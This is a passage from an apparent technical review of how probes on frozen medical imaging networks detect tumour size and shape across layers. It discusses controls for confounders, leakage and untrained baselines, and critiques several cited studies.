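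The comparison favours the local probe, because the radiologist's box already gives the lesion's position. Muthyala and colleagues therefore treat the local probe's scores as an upper limit for a system that would have to find the lesion itself. The random regions may also make the task too easy, because some may lie over the heart or abdomen, and a local probe could then score well on lung lesions by recognising lung tissue. The researchers expect a different choice of regions to change the absolute scores but not the gap between the local and CLS scores. That seems doubtful, because taking regions only from the lungs could lower the local score but would not change the CLS score.

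Their near-perfect local scores on artificial blur also warrant caution. A blurred square 4 pixels wide in the original X-ray is less than 1 pixel wide at BiomedCLIP's input size of 224 pixels, yet the local probe scored 0.998. A CNN trained on full-resolution windows around the same blur scored only 0.685. When the researchers altered 4-pixel squares at each network's own input size, which should be easier to detect, neither kind of probe detected them.

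One possible explanation is that the probe picked up a difference in pooling, since the study defines local pooling only for the altered images and the researchers may have pooled the clean ones differently. For altered squares of 16 and 32 pixels at the network's input size, the local probes scored between 0.69 and 0.99 and the CLS probes between 0.51 and 0.90. These scores still favour the patch tokens, but less strongly.

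CNNs can have the same weakness. A frozen ResNet-50, pretrained by a method related to those of DINOv2 and DINOv3, also scored 0.50 on the small blurs after average pooling. It scored 0.60 on a blur 64 pixels wide in one hospital's images, compared with 0.62 for DINOv2 and 0.72 for DINOv3. A ResNet-50 trained end to end to find artificial marks a few pixels wide scored at least 0.93, so the marks were detectable in the images. The researchers did not test the frozen CNN on real lesions, so the table has no CNN row.

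All of these probes detected lesions, and none predicted a lesion's size. A CLS probe for "above 20 mm" might score well even if it had no information about small masses, because the absence of any sign of a mass would suggest a small one.

### How scores change with depth

Several studies have examined medical transformers layer by layer, some with diagnostic or tissue classes as labels and others without labels. The broadest, *Lost in the Hype*, covers 14 medical models that answer questions about images. In each model, a connector passes the image encoder's output to a language model. The researchers probed every layer with a small two-layer network, classifying breast ultrasounds as normal, benign or malignant and detecting COVID-19 on CT and pneumonia on chest X-rays.

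On ultrasound and CT, accuracy usually rose through the early layers of the image encoder, peaked in the middle-to-deep layers and then fluctuated slightly. On chest X-rays, it sometimes fell steadily with depth. The X-ray curves are hard to interpret because accuracies were often between 70% and 80%, and 73% of the images in the full dataset show pneumonia. Always answering "pneumonia" could therefore be about as accurate, depending on the mix of images in the test set.

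The study also condenses each curve into a "feature health score". The score starts with the accuracy at the last layer, increases if that accuracy is higher than at the first and worst layers, and decreases if accuracy fluctuates along the way. If accuracy is 60%, 70%, 80% and 80% across four layers, the score is 98. If it is 80% at every layer, the score is only 80, although the last layer is equally good. A network can therefore score higher because its early layers were worse, and the full curve is more informative.

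A low probe score can also result from how the encoder was trained. In MedGemma-1.5-4B, one of the 14 models, a probe on the last layer of the image encoder reached 70% on chest X-rays and 86% on breast ultrasound. Training the encoder itself on each task raised these figures to 85% and 93%, so the same architecture could classify these images better than the probe on its frozen activations did.

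Taha and Lukmanov (2025), in *Where Do the Best Features Lie?*, classified endoscopic images with a frozen transformer and a linear classifier. Here too, performance peaked before the last layer, at a late-intermediate one. Their companion study, *Where semantics meets space* (2025), used a frozen encoder to outline polyps, which are growths on the lining of the bowel. Layer 12, an intermediate one, gave the best outlines.

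Outlining is more closely related to size and shape rules than classification is, because area and circularity can be computed from the outline. But the component that draws the outline uses information from every position in the image, so layer 12 may not be the best layer for a probe on pooled tokens.

*Layer by layer, module by module* attributes weaker scores in the deepest layers mainly to differences between the pretraining images and the images being probed. This could explain why a general-purpose transformer's scores peak in an early layer on endoscopy images. It also suggests that, on mammograms, scores could peak in a later layer for a transformer pretrained on mammograms than for the same architecture pretrained on photographs.

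If useful information is spread over several layers, a probe that combines them should do better than one on the last layer. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2026), using nine frozen transformers and 20 image datasets. They trained a small attention module to weight the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens from every layer. Balanced accuracy rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points over a linear probe on the last layer's CLS token.

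Two of the datasets were medical, and both had only diagnostic labels. For grading diabetic retinopathy, the baseline was 45.8%. Combining all layers added 6.9 points, while the same kind of probe on the last layer alone added 1.9, so most of the gain came from the earlier layers rather than the more flexible probe. For detecting tumour in patches of lymph node tissue, the baseline was 82.0%. The attention module added only 2.9 points, while a plain linear probe on all layers added 5.3. The researchers suspect the attention module overfitted. Attending to every token of the last layer added 5.0, so on this dataset spatial detail helped about as much as earlier layers.

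The probes put little weight on CLS tokens from early layers but used averaged patch tokens from many depths. This fits Raghu and colleagues' observation that the CLS token changes mostly in the second half of the network.

The web article *How BiomedCLIP Builds Its Understanding of Chest X-Rays, Layer by Layer* compares consecutive layers on 2,500 X-rays, without using labels, to find groups of images that the later layer brings closer together. The first blocks grouped images by brightness, visible wires and the style of the letters marked on the film. Between blocks 8 and 9 (counting from 0 to 11), these properties became less important, and a group with ground-glass opacities, hazy areas that can indicate pneumonia, became distinct. A group with unequal lung volumes also formed there.

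The article calls these results preliminary, and they rest on a handful of example images. The method shows only what changes between two layers, so it can miss a property that was already present and stayed the same. Even so, the early groupings suggest a risk in probing those layers. If larger tumours tend to come from one type of scanner, a probe for size could succeed by detecting the scanner type.

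In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) examined UNI, a 24-layer transformer for pathology. To build an activation atlas, they collected one layer's CLS tokens for many tissue patches and arranged them on a map with similar tokens close together. They divided the map into cells, averaged the tokens in each cell and generated an image that would produce that average. Early layers separated the tissue types poorly, middle layers showed coherent groups, and deeper layers were more detailed but more fragmented. The researchers chose layer 14 after inspecting all 24.

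Four pathologists then labelled the generated images. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 for nine types of colorectal tissue, 0.82 for a few broad cancer groups and 0.11 for the most detailed set of cancer subtypes. Pathologists also agreed less about real images of these subtypes, so the low figure may partly reflect the difficulty of the labels. The study did not measure the size or shape of anything in the tissue.

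### The closest test of tumour descriptors

In *Beyond the Encoder*, Pistos and Papież (2026) compared a transformer's internal numbers with measurements of tumours. They adapted SAM2, a foundation model that outlines objects in images and videos, to PET/CT scans. For each object, SAM2 produces an "object pointer", a vector of 256 numbers that helps it follow the object between video frames. The researchers treated the slices of a scan as frames and averaged the pointers from the slices with tumour.

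Researchers trained the model to outline tumours, froze it, and then trained a linear classifier on the averaged pointers. One task was to distinguish melanoma, lymphoma and lung cancer in 489 patients, and the other was to predict whether head and neck cancer would return within two years in 427 patients. The pointers contained information useful for both tasks, although the model had been trained only to outline tumours. They were also associated with radiomics features.

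These associations do not show that an ordinary diagnostic transformer encodes tumour size. SAM2 was trained to reproduce masks, which directly determine size and shape. It also received a box around the tumour on the central slice, based on the true mask with small random changes, so the pointer could reflect the approximate width and height of the tumour given by the box. The study tested the pointers at only one point near the end of the network, so it provides no layer curve for tumour descriptors.

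The only other evidence on descriptors is the negative result for a vision transformer in Prinzi and colleagues' breast ultrasound study, which tested single features rather than a probe that combines them.

### Imperceptible changes to an image

*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (Shams, Islam and colleagues, 2025) showed that image changes too small to see can greatly alter a medical transformer's activations. An algorithm repeatedly adjusted an image's pixels to bring its final activation vector closer to that of a target image with a different diagnosis. After every step, the algorithm limited the change to each pixel. The strictest limit was 0.02, which is 2% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

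In one set of retinal photographs, the altered images looked the same as the originals, but their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the target and only 0.34 with the original (1 means the same direction). The network's accuracy at grading retinopathy fell from 81% to about 5%, which is worse than guessing among the five grades, because the algorithm had steered each image towards a wrong grade. On a second retinal dataset, accuracy fell from 87% to about 27%. The accuracy of a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers fell from 91% to 18% on blood cells and from 74% to 52% on skin lesions.

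A probe's prediction depends only on the activations. If someone altered an image of a 10 mm mass until its activations matched those for a 40 mm mass, a size probe on that layer would predict about 40 mm, even though the mass looked unchanged. Shams and colleagues did not test size, but their results suggest that a probe that scores well on ordinary images can still be wrong about the tumour after some small changes to the image.

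They conclude that the representations are not semantically meaningful, which goes further than their evidence. The algorithm searched for harmful changes, which ordinary scanner noise is unlikely to contain. A layer could encode tumour size reliably across normal scans and still be vulnerable to such a search. The results also give no reason to trust probes of CNNs more. CNNs are vulnerable to deliberate changes too, and the researchers cite studies in which transformers resisted typical attacks better. A more practical check would measure how much the predicted diameter varies between two scans of the same tumour.

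### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of layer curves isolates the effect of architecture only if the CNN and the transformer have the same pretraining images, training method and patients for the diagnostic task. They should also diagnose about equally well. In the chest X-ray study, the frozen ResNet-50 was trained with a method similar to DINOv2's, but on about 1.3 million images instead of 142 million.

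The test data is easier to match. *Frozen Vision Transformer and Convolutional Representations for Endoscopic Anatomical Image Classification* (2026) is a public dataset of activations from 13 CNNs and transformers on the same collection of endoscopic images. All 13 have scores from the same cross-validation procedure. However, the labels are anatomical classes, and a shared test does not remove differences in pretraining.

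Resolution has to match in millimetres per pixel as well as in input size. The frozen ResNet-50 received 224-pixel images, while some of the transformers received 518-pixel images. Even if both receive 224 pixels, the last maps of ResNet-50 have one position per 32 pixels, while a transformer with 16-pixel patches has one token per 16 pixels. These spacings are 50 mm and 25 mm on the 350 mm film, so averaging the positions that overlap a tumour would include more surrounding tissue in the CNN than in the transformer.

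The pooling method should also be the same for both networks. Comparing a CNN's averaged feature maps with a transformer's CLS token mixes the effect of the architecture with that of the pooling. Averaging the transformer's patch tokens is a closer match, and researchers who have lesion masks can also average over only the lesion in both networks.

*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) makes two differently built encoders more comparable. It avoids the CLS token, takes four layers from each encoder, and applies the same projection strategy and the same kind of attention pooling to both. The combined vectors still differ in length, with 4,096 and 3,072 numbers. Because the layers are merged, the scores cannot show how the encoders differ with depth.

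Expressing depth as a percentage, as Odonnat and colleagues do, does not necessarily match up the stages of processing in different networks, since half of a ResNet resembled only about a quarter of a transformer. It is therefore better to compare whole curves of score against depth than scores at a single depth. For example, one could record the depth at which each network first reaches 90% of its highest score above the baseline, with a bootstrap interval for that depth.

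## When does a high probe score mislead?

A probe can predict a tumour's size or shape accurately even if the diagnostic network learned nothing about either. Overlap between training and test images may inflate the score, an untrained network might do equally well, or the label may be easy to predict from the pixels. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the feature. Each explanation needs its own control experiment, because a control that rules out one usually doesn't rule out the others.

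### Random labels and selectivity

The best-known control comes from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A probe could succeed because the activations encode grammar, or because it recognises each word and has memorised its usual tag. To measure this memorisation, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Grammar does not help with this control task. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

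| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well on the real tags, but the large neural network could learn almost any tagging, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

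When researchers probe language models, the same word appears in both the training and the test text, but in diagnostic imaging a patient should appear in only one set. If every patient is given a random label, memorising the training patients doesn't help a probe predict the labels of test patients. Its test AUC on the random labels should be close to 0.5 however flexible it is, so selectivity (the AUC on real labels minus the AUC on random ones) adds little to the ordinary test score.

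The control is still useful for finding leaks. If a probe consistently predicts random patient labels on the test set, some patients must be in both the training and test sets. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, found such overlap in a public collection of 7,216 brain MRI images. 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate among the training images, and of the 305 test images with known patient identities, 296 came from patients who also had training images. The rest of the collection had no patient identities to which random labels could be assigned, so Asare searched it for duplicates by comparing pixels.

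For continuous labels such as diameter, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a convenient score called error reduction. The baseline is the average error of ten probes, each trained after shuffling the true values among the examples. The error reduction is 1 minus the ratio of the real probe's error to this baseline. If a probe is off by 3 mm on real diameters and by 8 mm on shuffled ones, the error reduction is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.

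Random labels do not always isolate what the probe contributes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the classifier with prompts to the language model. The method reached 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe. Activations that encode which word is present already contain enough information to look up its random tag.

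A more serious limitation for tumours is that shuffling the labels breaks every link between image and label, including links through confounders. If a probe for "irregular" detects only size, its score falls sharply on shuffled labels, just as a true shape probe's would. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property.

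### Untrained and memorising networks

A probe can also score highly on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on a network with random weights that received ELMo's word vectors as input, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random network and 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained layers. The probe on the second trained layer apparently relied less on recognising individual words. So even when a probe is equally accurate on trained and untrained networks, training may have changed how it reaches that accuracy.

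A network with random weights can still preserve information about a tumour's size. Its convolutions respond differently to a bright mass than to darker tissue, so the average of a feature map can change with the area of the mass. To measure this effect, researchers can give the diagnostic network random weights and repeat the probing procedure with the same pooling and choice of penalties. Several random versions are better than one because their scores vary. The gap between the trained and untrained scores at each layer shows how much easier training made the feature to decode.

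Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, also probed networks that had memorised wrong labels. They trained networks with six hidden layers to read handwritten digits, after replacing between none and all of the training labels with random ones. A network trained only on random labels can fit them only by memorising the images. Even so, probes recovered the digit's area best from the first layer of every network, and the R² there did not depend on the share of wrong labels. In deeper layers, R² fell as that share rose.

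The digits are bright strokes on a black background, so adding up the pixels gives roughly their area, and almost any first layer would preserve that sum. A network can therefore score high for size in an early layer without having learned anything useful about its task. The deeper layers are more informative, because area remained decodable there only when most of the labels were correct.

In a second experiment, Graziani and colleagues trained Inception v3 on photographs of textures and probed it for 17 measures of colour and texture. R² was clearly lower in the memorising network than in the normally trained one for some measures, such as contrast and the share of orange pixels, but similar in both networks for others, such as energy and the share of green pixels. The result for one measure therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

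Their comparison with a randomly weighted network does not show that the random network lacked the information. For four of the measures, the probes on the random network had mean squared errors between 200,000 and 2 million, while the errors on the trained networks were all below 0.3. The researchers take this as evidence that training drastically improves the probes. But the colour measures are shares of the image's pixels, so always guessing one half would give an error of at most 0.25. Errors this large suggest that the regression itself was unstable, and a penalty on large weights might have given a very different result.

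A network trained on tumour images with shuffled diagnoses would be a good second control. Its filters have adapted to medical images, but it cannot have learned what distinguishes malignant from benign tumours. If a probe can decode tumour size equally well from this network and from one trained on the correct diagnoses, then learning the diagnosis did not make size decodable.

### Pixels and backgrounds

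Researchers can also fit the same probe without the network, to a shrunken copy of the image, say 32 × 32 pixels, and to a few simple measures such as average brightness and the share of pixels above a threshold. In crops that show a bright mass on dark tissue, the share of bright pixels may predict the area of the mass very well. If that share gives an R² of 0.75 and the best layer gives 0.80, the network has made size only slightly easier to decode.

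A low pixel score is less informative because a linear probe can miss patterns in raw pixels, as it did with Muthyala and colleagues' blurred X-rays. The baseline should therefore include simple nonlinear measures as well as the pixels.

Another approach is to hide the part of the image that should matter. Asare did this with the brain MRI collection, which has four classes (three types of tumour and no tumour), so guessing would give 25% accuracy. A program estimated the outline of the brain in each image. Asare then trained logistic regression probes on frozen, pretrained networks using full images, images with everything outside the brain blacked out, or images with the brain blacked out.

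| Frozen network | Full image | Brain only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny (CNN) | 91.5% | 90.8% | 84.1% |
| DINOv2-L (transformer) | 93.0% | 93.4% | 88.5% |
| MedSigLIP-448 (transformer) | 93.8% | 94.4% | 85.3% |

The probes could usually predict an image's class even after the brain was blacked out, probably mainly because the collection combines several older datasets. Of the 400 test images without a tumour, 391 came from one of these datasets, while most of the tumour images came from others. A probe that can identify the dataset can therefore often predict whether an image shows a tumour. Near-duplicates probably helped too, since they have the same background as the original. The black area may also reveal the outline of the head, and therefore the direction of the slice.

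When Asare fine-tuned networks on full images and then tested them on backgrounds alone, accuracy fell to between 26% and 40%. This is consistent with the table, because the probes were trained on background-only images and could use any clue in them, whereas the fine-tuned networks were not trained on any. The probe results show that the background contains information about the class. The fine-tuned networks seem to rely mainly on the brain, since blacking out the background lowered their accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

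The fine-tuned activations still contained information about the source of the images. A linear classifier on these activations identified which of two older datasets a tumour image came from 82–86% of the time, compared with 71% for always naming the larger dataset. MedSigLIP-448 had the highest figure. Its diagnostic accuracy fell from 95% on the original test set to 78% on 1,675 images from another dataset, while another transformer, ViT-L/16, stayed at 95%. Asare suggests that MedSigLIP's activations encode more about the source but does not consider this proven. Either way, testing probes on images from a hospital that contributed no training images is a sensible precaution.

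If researchers running a background test for tumour size black out exactly the pixels in the tumour mask, the black area has the same size and shape as the tumour, and a probe can measure that area instead of using the background. They can avoid this by covering every tumour with a box of one fixed size, larger than the largest tumour.

### Size as a stand-in for shape

None of these controls reliably catches a probe that detects the wrong property of the tumour. Suppose that tumour size and irregularity have a correlation of 0.6, and that a layer's activations encode size but nothing about shape. A probe trained to predict irregularity from this layer can only predict size, and its output correlates with size at 0.9.

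With every quantity rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the output equals 0.9 × size plus noise. The correlation between size and irregularity is 0.6, so if the noise is unrelated to irregularity, the output's correlation with irregularity is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and R² is 0.54² = 0.29. That would look like a moderately successful shape probe, although the activations contain no information about shape beyond what size implies.

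The quickest check is to predict irregularity from the measured diameter alone. In this example, that gives an R² of 0.6² = 0.36, which is higher than the probe's. But a probe that contains some shape information could also score below 0.36, so it is better to test whether adding the probe's output to the diameter improves the prediction, which it would not do here.

The partial correlation expresses the same idea in one number. If *r*₁ is the output's correlation with irregularity, *r*₂ its correlation with size, and *r*₃ the correlation between size and irregularity, then the correlation that remains after accounting for size is:

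(*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²))

For the probe above, the numerator is 0.54 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0. If the output had correlated with irregularity at 0.70 instead, the result would be 0.16/0.35 = 0.46, which would be evidence of shape information.

Unlike this formula, matching does not assume that the relationships are linear. For each irregular tumour, researchers pick a smooth one whose diameter is within, say, 1 mm, and discard tumours without a match. Size is then almost the same in both groups, so a probe that detects only size gets an AUC of about 0.5. If researchers match the training set as well as the test set, size no longer helps the probe predict irregularity during training, so the concept vector is less influenced by size.

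Testing within size bands keeps more of the data, but the bands have to be narrow. The table shows how the size-only probe performs if the same linear relationships hold in every band.

| Spread of sizes within a band, compared with all tumours | Correlation with irregularity | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no bands) | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Shuffling labels within each band combines this approach with a control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a written chain of reasoning into the model will lead to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffles the labels among states at the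 same position, which preserves their link with position but breaks any other link with the states. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

To check whether a probe for irregularity relies only on tumour size, researchers can shuffle the irregularity labels among tumours of similar size. A probe that used only size would score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, so a clearly higher score on the real labels must come from something other than size.

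Even when tumours are matched on size, a high probe score may reflect something other than shape. Irregular tumours may also be brighter, or come more often from one hospital, and researchers can only match on properties they have recorded. Errors in the masks weaken matching too, because two tumours with the same recorded diameter may differ in true size. If size and irregularity are strongly correlated, there may be few large smooth tumours or small irregular ones to match, so the result would apply mainly to medium-sized tumours.

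### Drains and scanners in chest X-rays

Some confounders come from treatment or equipment instead of the disease. Patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) often have a chest drain, so a classifier can do well by finding the drain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They used 17 linear probes to predict the disease from its frozen ResNet-50, with one probe after each of the 16 blocks and one at the end. They then compared the probes' confidence, the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, between groups of patients.

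In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, noise spread across the image affected early layers, while a small coloured square affected later ones. Pedersen and colleagues expected chest drains to behave like the square and differences between scanners to behave like the noise. For pneumothorax in one dataset, confidence stayed low until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with the disease but stayed below 0.25 for those without. Among patients without the disease, it was higher for those with a drain. In a second dataset, which had images from two makes of scanner, confidence for pneumothorax jumped at block 3.

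The researchers call these patterns signs of shortcut learning, but the evidence is fairly weak. The rise at block 13 separates sick from healthy patients whether or not they have a drain, so it could reflect the disease itself. Higher confidence for a healthy patient with a drain could also mean the model is more certain that the patient is healthy, which a drain shortcut would not explain. In the second dataset, one make of scanner had only four test images with pneumothorax. Its images also have a letter R in the corner, which could act as a localised shortcut, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot tell the two explanations apart.

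Their AUC scores allow a more direct check. The final probe scored 0.839 on all patients in the first dataset, 0.840 on those with drains and 0.812 on those without. Drains cannot help rank patients within either group, because everyone in it has the same drain status, yet the scores barely fall. Drains also predicted pneumothorax poorly in this test set. They were present in 63% of patients with pneumothorax and 46% of the others, so ranking patients by drains alone would give an AUC of only 0.59. By this measure, drains account for little of the final probe's score.

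The drain labels limit this conclusion. For patients without pneumothorax, the labels came from another network, and when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of the images, three labelled "no drain" contained one. Wrong labels leave patients with and without drains in the same group, so some of the shortcut could remain within it. The probes also ranked cases well, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91, but were overconfident in all three tasks, so their probabilities were not reliable.

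### What a concept vector stands for

A confounded probe also yields a confounded concept vector. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Explaining Explainability* using artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, where they controlled which properties occurred together. When every combination was equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated. When only triangles could be red, the two vectors became slightly similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost the same.

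This entanglement affects sensitivity scores. In the dataset where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the definition. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so the researchers think it probably did not use colour. Perfect recognition does not rule this out, because a network could use red as extra evidence and still recognise triangles of other colours. Either way, the TCAV score cannot separate the effect of colour from that of shape. The same would apply to "large" and "irregular" if most large tumours in the probe's training set were irregular.

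Accurate probes can still give TCAV scores that are inconsistent across layers. Probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer, but for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Nicolson and colleagues prove that vectors from two layers can have the same effect on every image only if the computation between the layers has a very restricted form, essentially linear apart from a repeating component. Complete disagreement between layers was rare, but there was substantial disagreement for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial images and 14% in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs.

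Concept vectors can also depend on position. If the training images show stripes only on the left, the vector represents "stripes on the left". For a class defined by striped triangles on the left, vectors trained on left-side stripes gave high TCAV scores, while those trained on right-side stripes often gave no significant result. A tumour probe on flattened activations could have the same problem if most of the irregular tumours in its training images were in one part of the image.

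The researchers then applied these checks to a ResNet-50 that detected melanoma with an AUC of 0.91. They trained vectors for clinical features, such as irregular streaks, and for possible confounders, such as a ruler in the image. Probes for the clinical features were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random images, but accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negative examples were images that a specialist had labelled as lacking the feature.

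The higher-scoring probes had less meaningful vectors. The vectors for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" should point in different directions, but each was now more similar to the other than to any other feature. Both probes used the same images without such structures as negative examples, so both had probably learned to detect whether the structures were present. The researchers concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could support meaningful TCAV scores. A probe for irregular tumours should therefore use smooth tumours of similar size as negative examples, because normal tissue would teach it to detect tumours rather than irregularity.

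Probes for the confounders were 80–90% accurate, but their TCAV scores remained hard to interpret. The ruler's score in one layer suggested that it made a malignant prediction more likely, and its score in another suggested that it made one less likely, although probe accuracy differed by less than a percentage point between the two layers. Nicolson and colleagues recommend training vectors in several layers, checking that related features have the expected similarities, and mapping how much each position contributes to a vector. Randomly flipping the training images made the confounder probes more accurate, which suggests that position had biased them.

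Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested more directly whether accuracy shows that a probe has learned the intended concept. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, on a late layer of a ResNet-50. For each object, they collected images without it that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object. Although the second probes were trained only on images without the object, they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard probes. The vectors of the two probes for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

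Some of that similarity is built into the method, because the first probe selected the images that trained the second. A false positive for "horse" may show a cow, which shares real features with a horse. The result therefore shows that a probe can reach 74% without a single correct example, but not that most of a standard probe's accuracy comes from irrelevant clues.

The researchers also replaced the background of each test image with a random one and called the resulting score "hard accuracy". They compared standard probes with probes that learned to mark the object's position using its mask, and calculated how much of each probe's positive evidence came from inside the object. "Pooled" probes use the same weights at every position.

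| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83% | 55% | 16% |
| Standard, pooled | 85% | 57% | 19% |
| Trained with masks | 63% | 59% | 23% |
| Trained with masks, pooled | 73% | 61% | 23% |
| Average of both vectors, pooled | 85% | 59% | 21% |

With new backgrounds, the standard probes did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Training with masks helped, but even the best probes were right only 61% of the time. Part of the drop may come from the editing, since a cut-out object on a random background looks unlike the network's training images. The standard probes were also easy to mislead because each had only 100 training images and no penalty on large weights, and some of the objects filled as little as 1% of the picture.

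Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend pooling, masks where they are available, and more training images. They also measure how much a probe's output changes when they flip an image, add noise or remove its colour. Pooling made the probes particularly robust to flipping. Noise and flips are suitable tests for tumour size because neither changes the true diameter. However, training a probe to mark the tumour's position is a different task from training it to predict the diameter.

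The false-positive test is easier to apply to shape labels. Researchers could collect smooth tumours that a probe misclassifies as irregular and train a second probe to separate them from other smooth tumours. If the second probe detects truly irregular tumours almost as well as the first, the first may rely heavily on something other than irregularity. Comparing the diameters of the false positives and the other smooth tumours would show whether size is the likely cause.

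## Does the best-scoring layer show where a feature is encoded?

The best-scoring layer shows where a particular probe can predict a feature most easily. It does not show where the network first computes the feature, or where later layers get it from. A statement such as "layer 8 encodes tumour shape" hides this difference, because it can mean at least four things:

- Layer 8's activations contain information about shape in some form.
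- A linear probe can predict shape from those activations.
- The network first computes shape at layer 8.
- Later layers get their information about shape from layer 8.

A layer curve supports the second claim, but only for the kind of probe and pooling that produced it. If controls rule out confounders, a high score also supports the first claim. A low score does not refute the first claim, because the information may be there in a form the probe cannot use. The third claim requires evidence that no earlier layer represents shape in any form. The fourth requires experiments that alter layer 8 and measure the effect on the output.

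*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a paper on language models, criticises studies that probe many layers and report the best one, because this confuses where a concept is stored with where a probe recovers it best. The same problem arises in medical imaging, where *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) used probe scores across layers to find where a pretrained network's advantage over a randomly initialised one "originates". Probes on the two networks did equally well at the shallowest of five stages, and the gap was largest at the fourth. But the best AUC there was only 0.605, compared with 0.840 for a fine-tuned version that also received masks. With scores this low, the advantage could easily begin earlier, in a form that a linear probe on averaged activations cannot detect.

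### How scores can rise without new information

A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what depth can add. In a trained network that involves no randomness, the image determines the activations of layer 5, and these determine the activations of layer 8. If *I* is the mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another), then:

*I*(label; layer 8) ≤ *I*(label; layer 5) ≤ *I*(label; image)

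A later layer cannot add information about a tumour's shape, but it can make the information easier to use. Suppose the label is "between 6 and 8 mm", and one activation in layer 5 equals the nodule's diameter. A linear probe can only split the diameters at a single threshold, so it cannot pick out the middle band. If layer 6 outputs the diameter's distance from 7 mm, a threshold at 1 mm separates the band. The probe scores higher on layer 6 even though that layer holds less information, since 5 mm and 9 mm nodules now produce the same output.

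Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) demonstrated the effect with *i-RevNet*, a CNN that discards no information before its final step, so the original image can be recovered from any earlier layer. They averaged each layer's feature maps and trained linear classifiers on these averages to recognise 100 ImageNet categories. Accuracy still rose with depth, much as it did in an ordinary ResNet.

The inequality applies to a layer's complete activations and need not hold for their average. Layer 8's average depends on everything in layer 5, including details that layer 5's average leaves out, so the average can gain information with depth. A transformer's CLS token can also gain information with depth, since it collects information from the patch tokens.

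Skip connections create another exception. Alain and Bengio trained a 128-layer network with a connection that carried the input past the first half. They found no useful signal when they probed the bypassed half, although the later layers learned the task. In a ResNet, the inequality still holds between complete block outputs, but not between a layer inside a block and the block's output, because the skip connection carries information around that layer.

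*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) concludes from the inequality that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. With a perfect probe and complete activations, scores could only stay level or fall from one layer to the next. Such a probe is therefore a poor tool for comparing layers, and the same paper calls for a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

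### Measuring how accessible a feature is

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one such definition. They first fix a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Usable information is then the amount by which the activations reduce the lowest average prediction loss that the family can achieve:

usable information = best loss without the activations − best loss with them

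If half of the tumours are large, the best prediction of whether a tumour is large, made without any activations, has an average loss of 1 bit per tumour. If the best linear probe reduces this loss to 0.7 bits at layer 5 and 0.4 bits at layer 8, the usable information is 0.3 bits at layer 5 and 0.6 bits at layer 8. Usable information can rise with depth when the predictors are restricted, here to linear probes, just as decrypting a message makes it more useful to a reader without adding information. If any predictor were allowed, usable information would equal mutual information, which cannot rise with depth.

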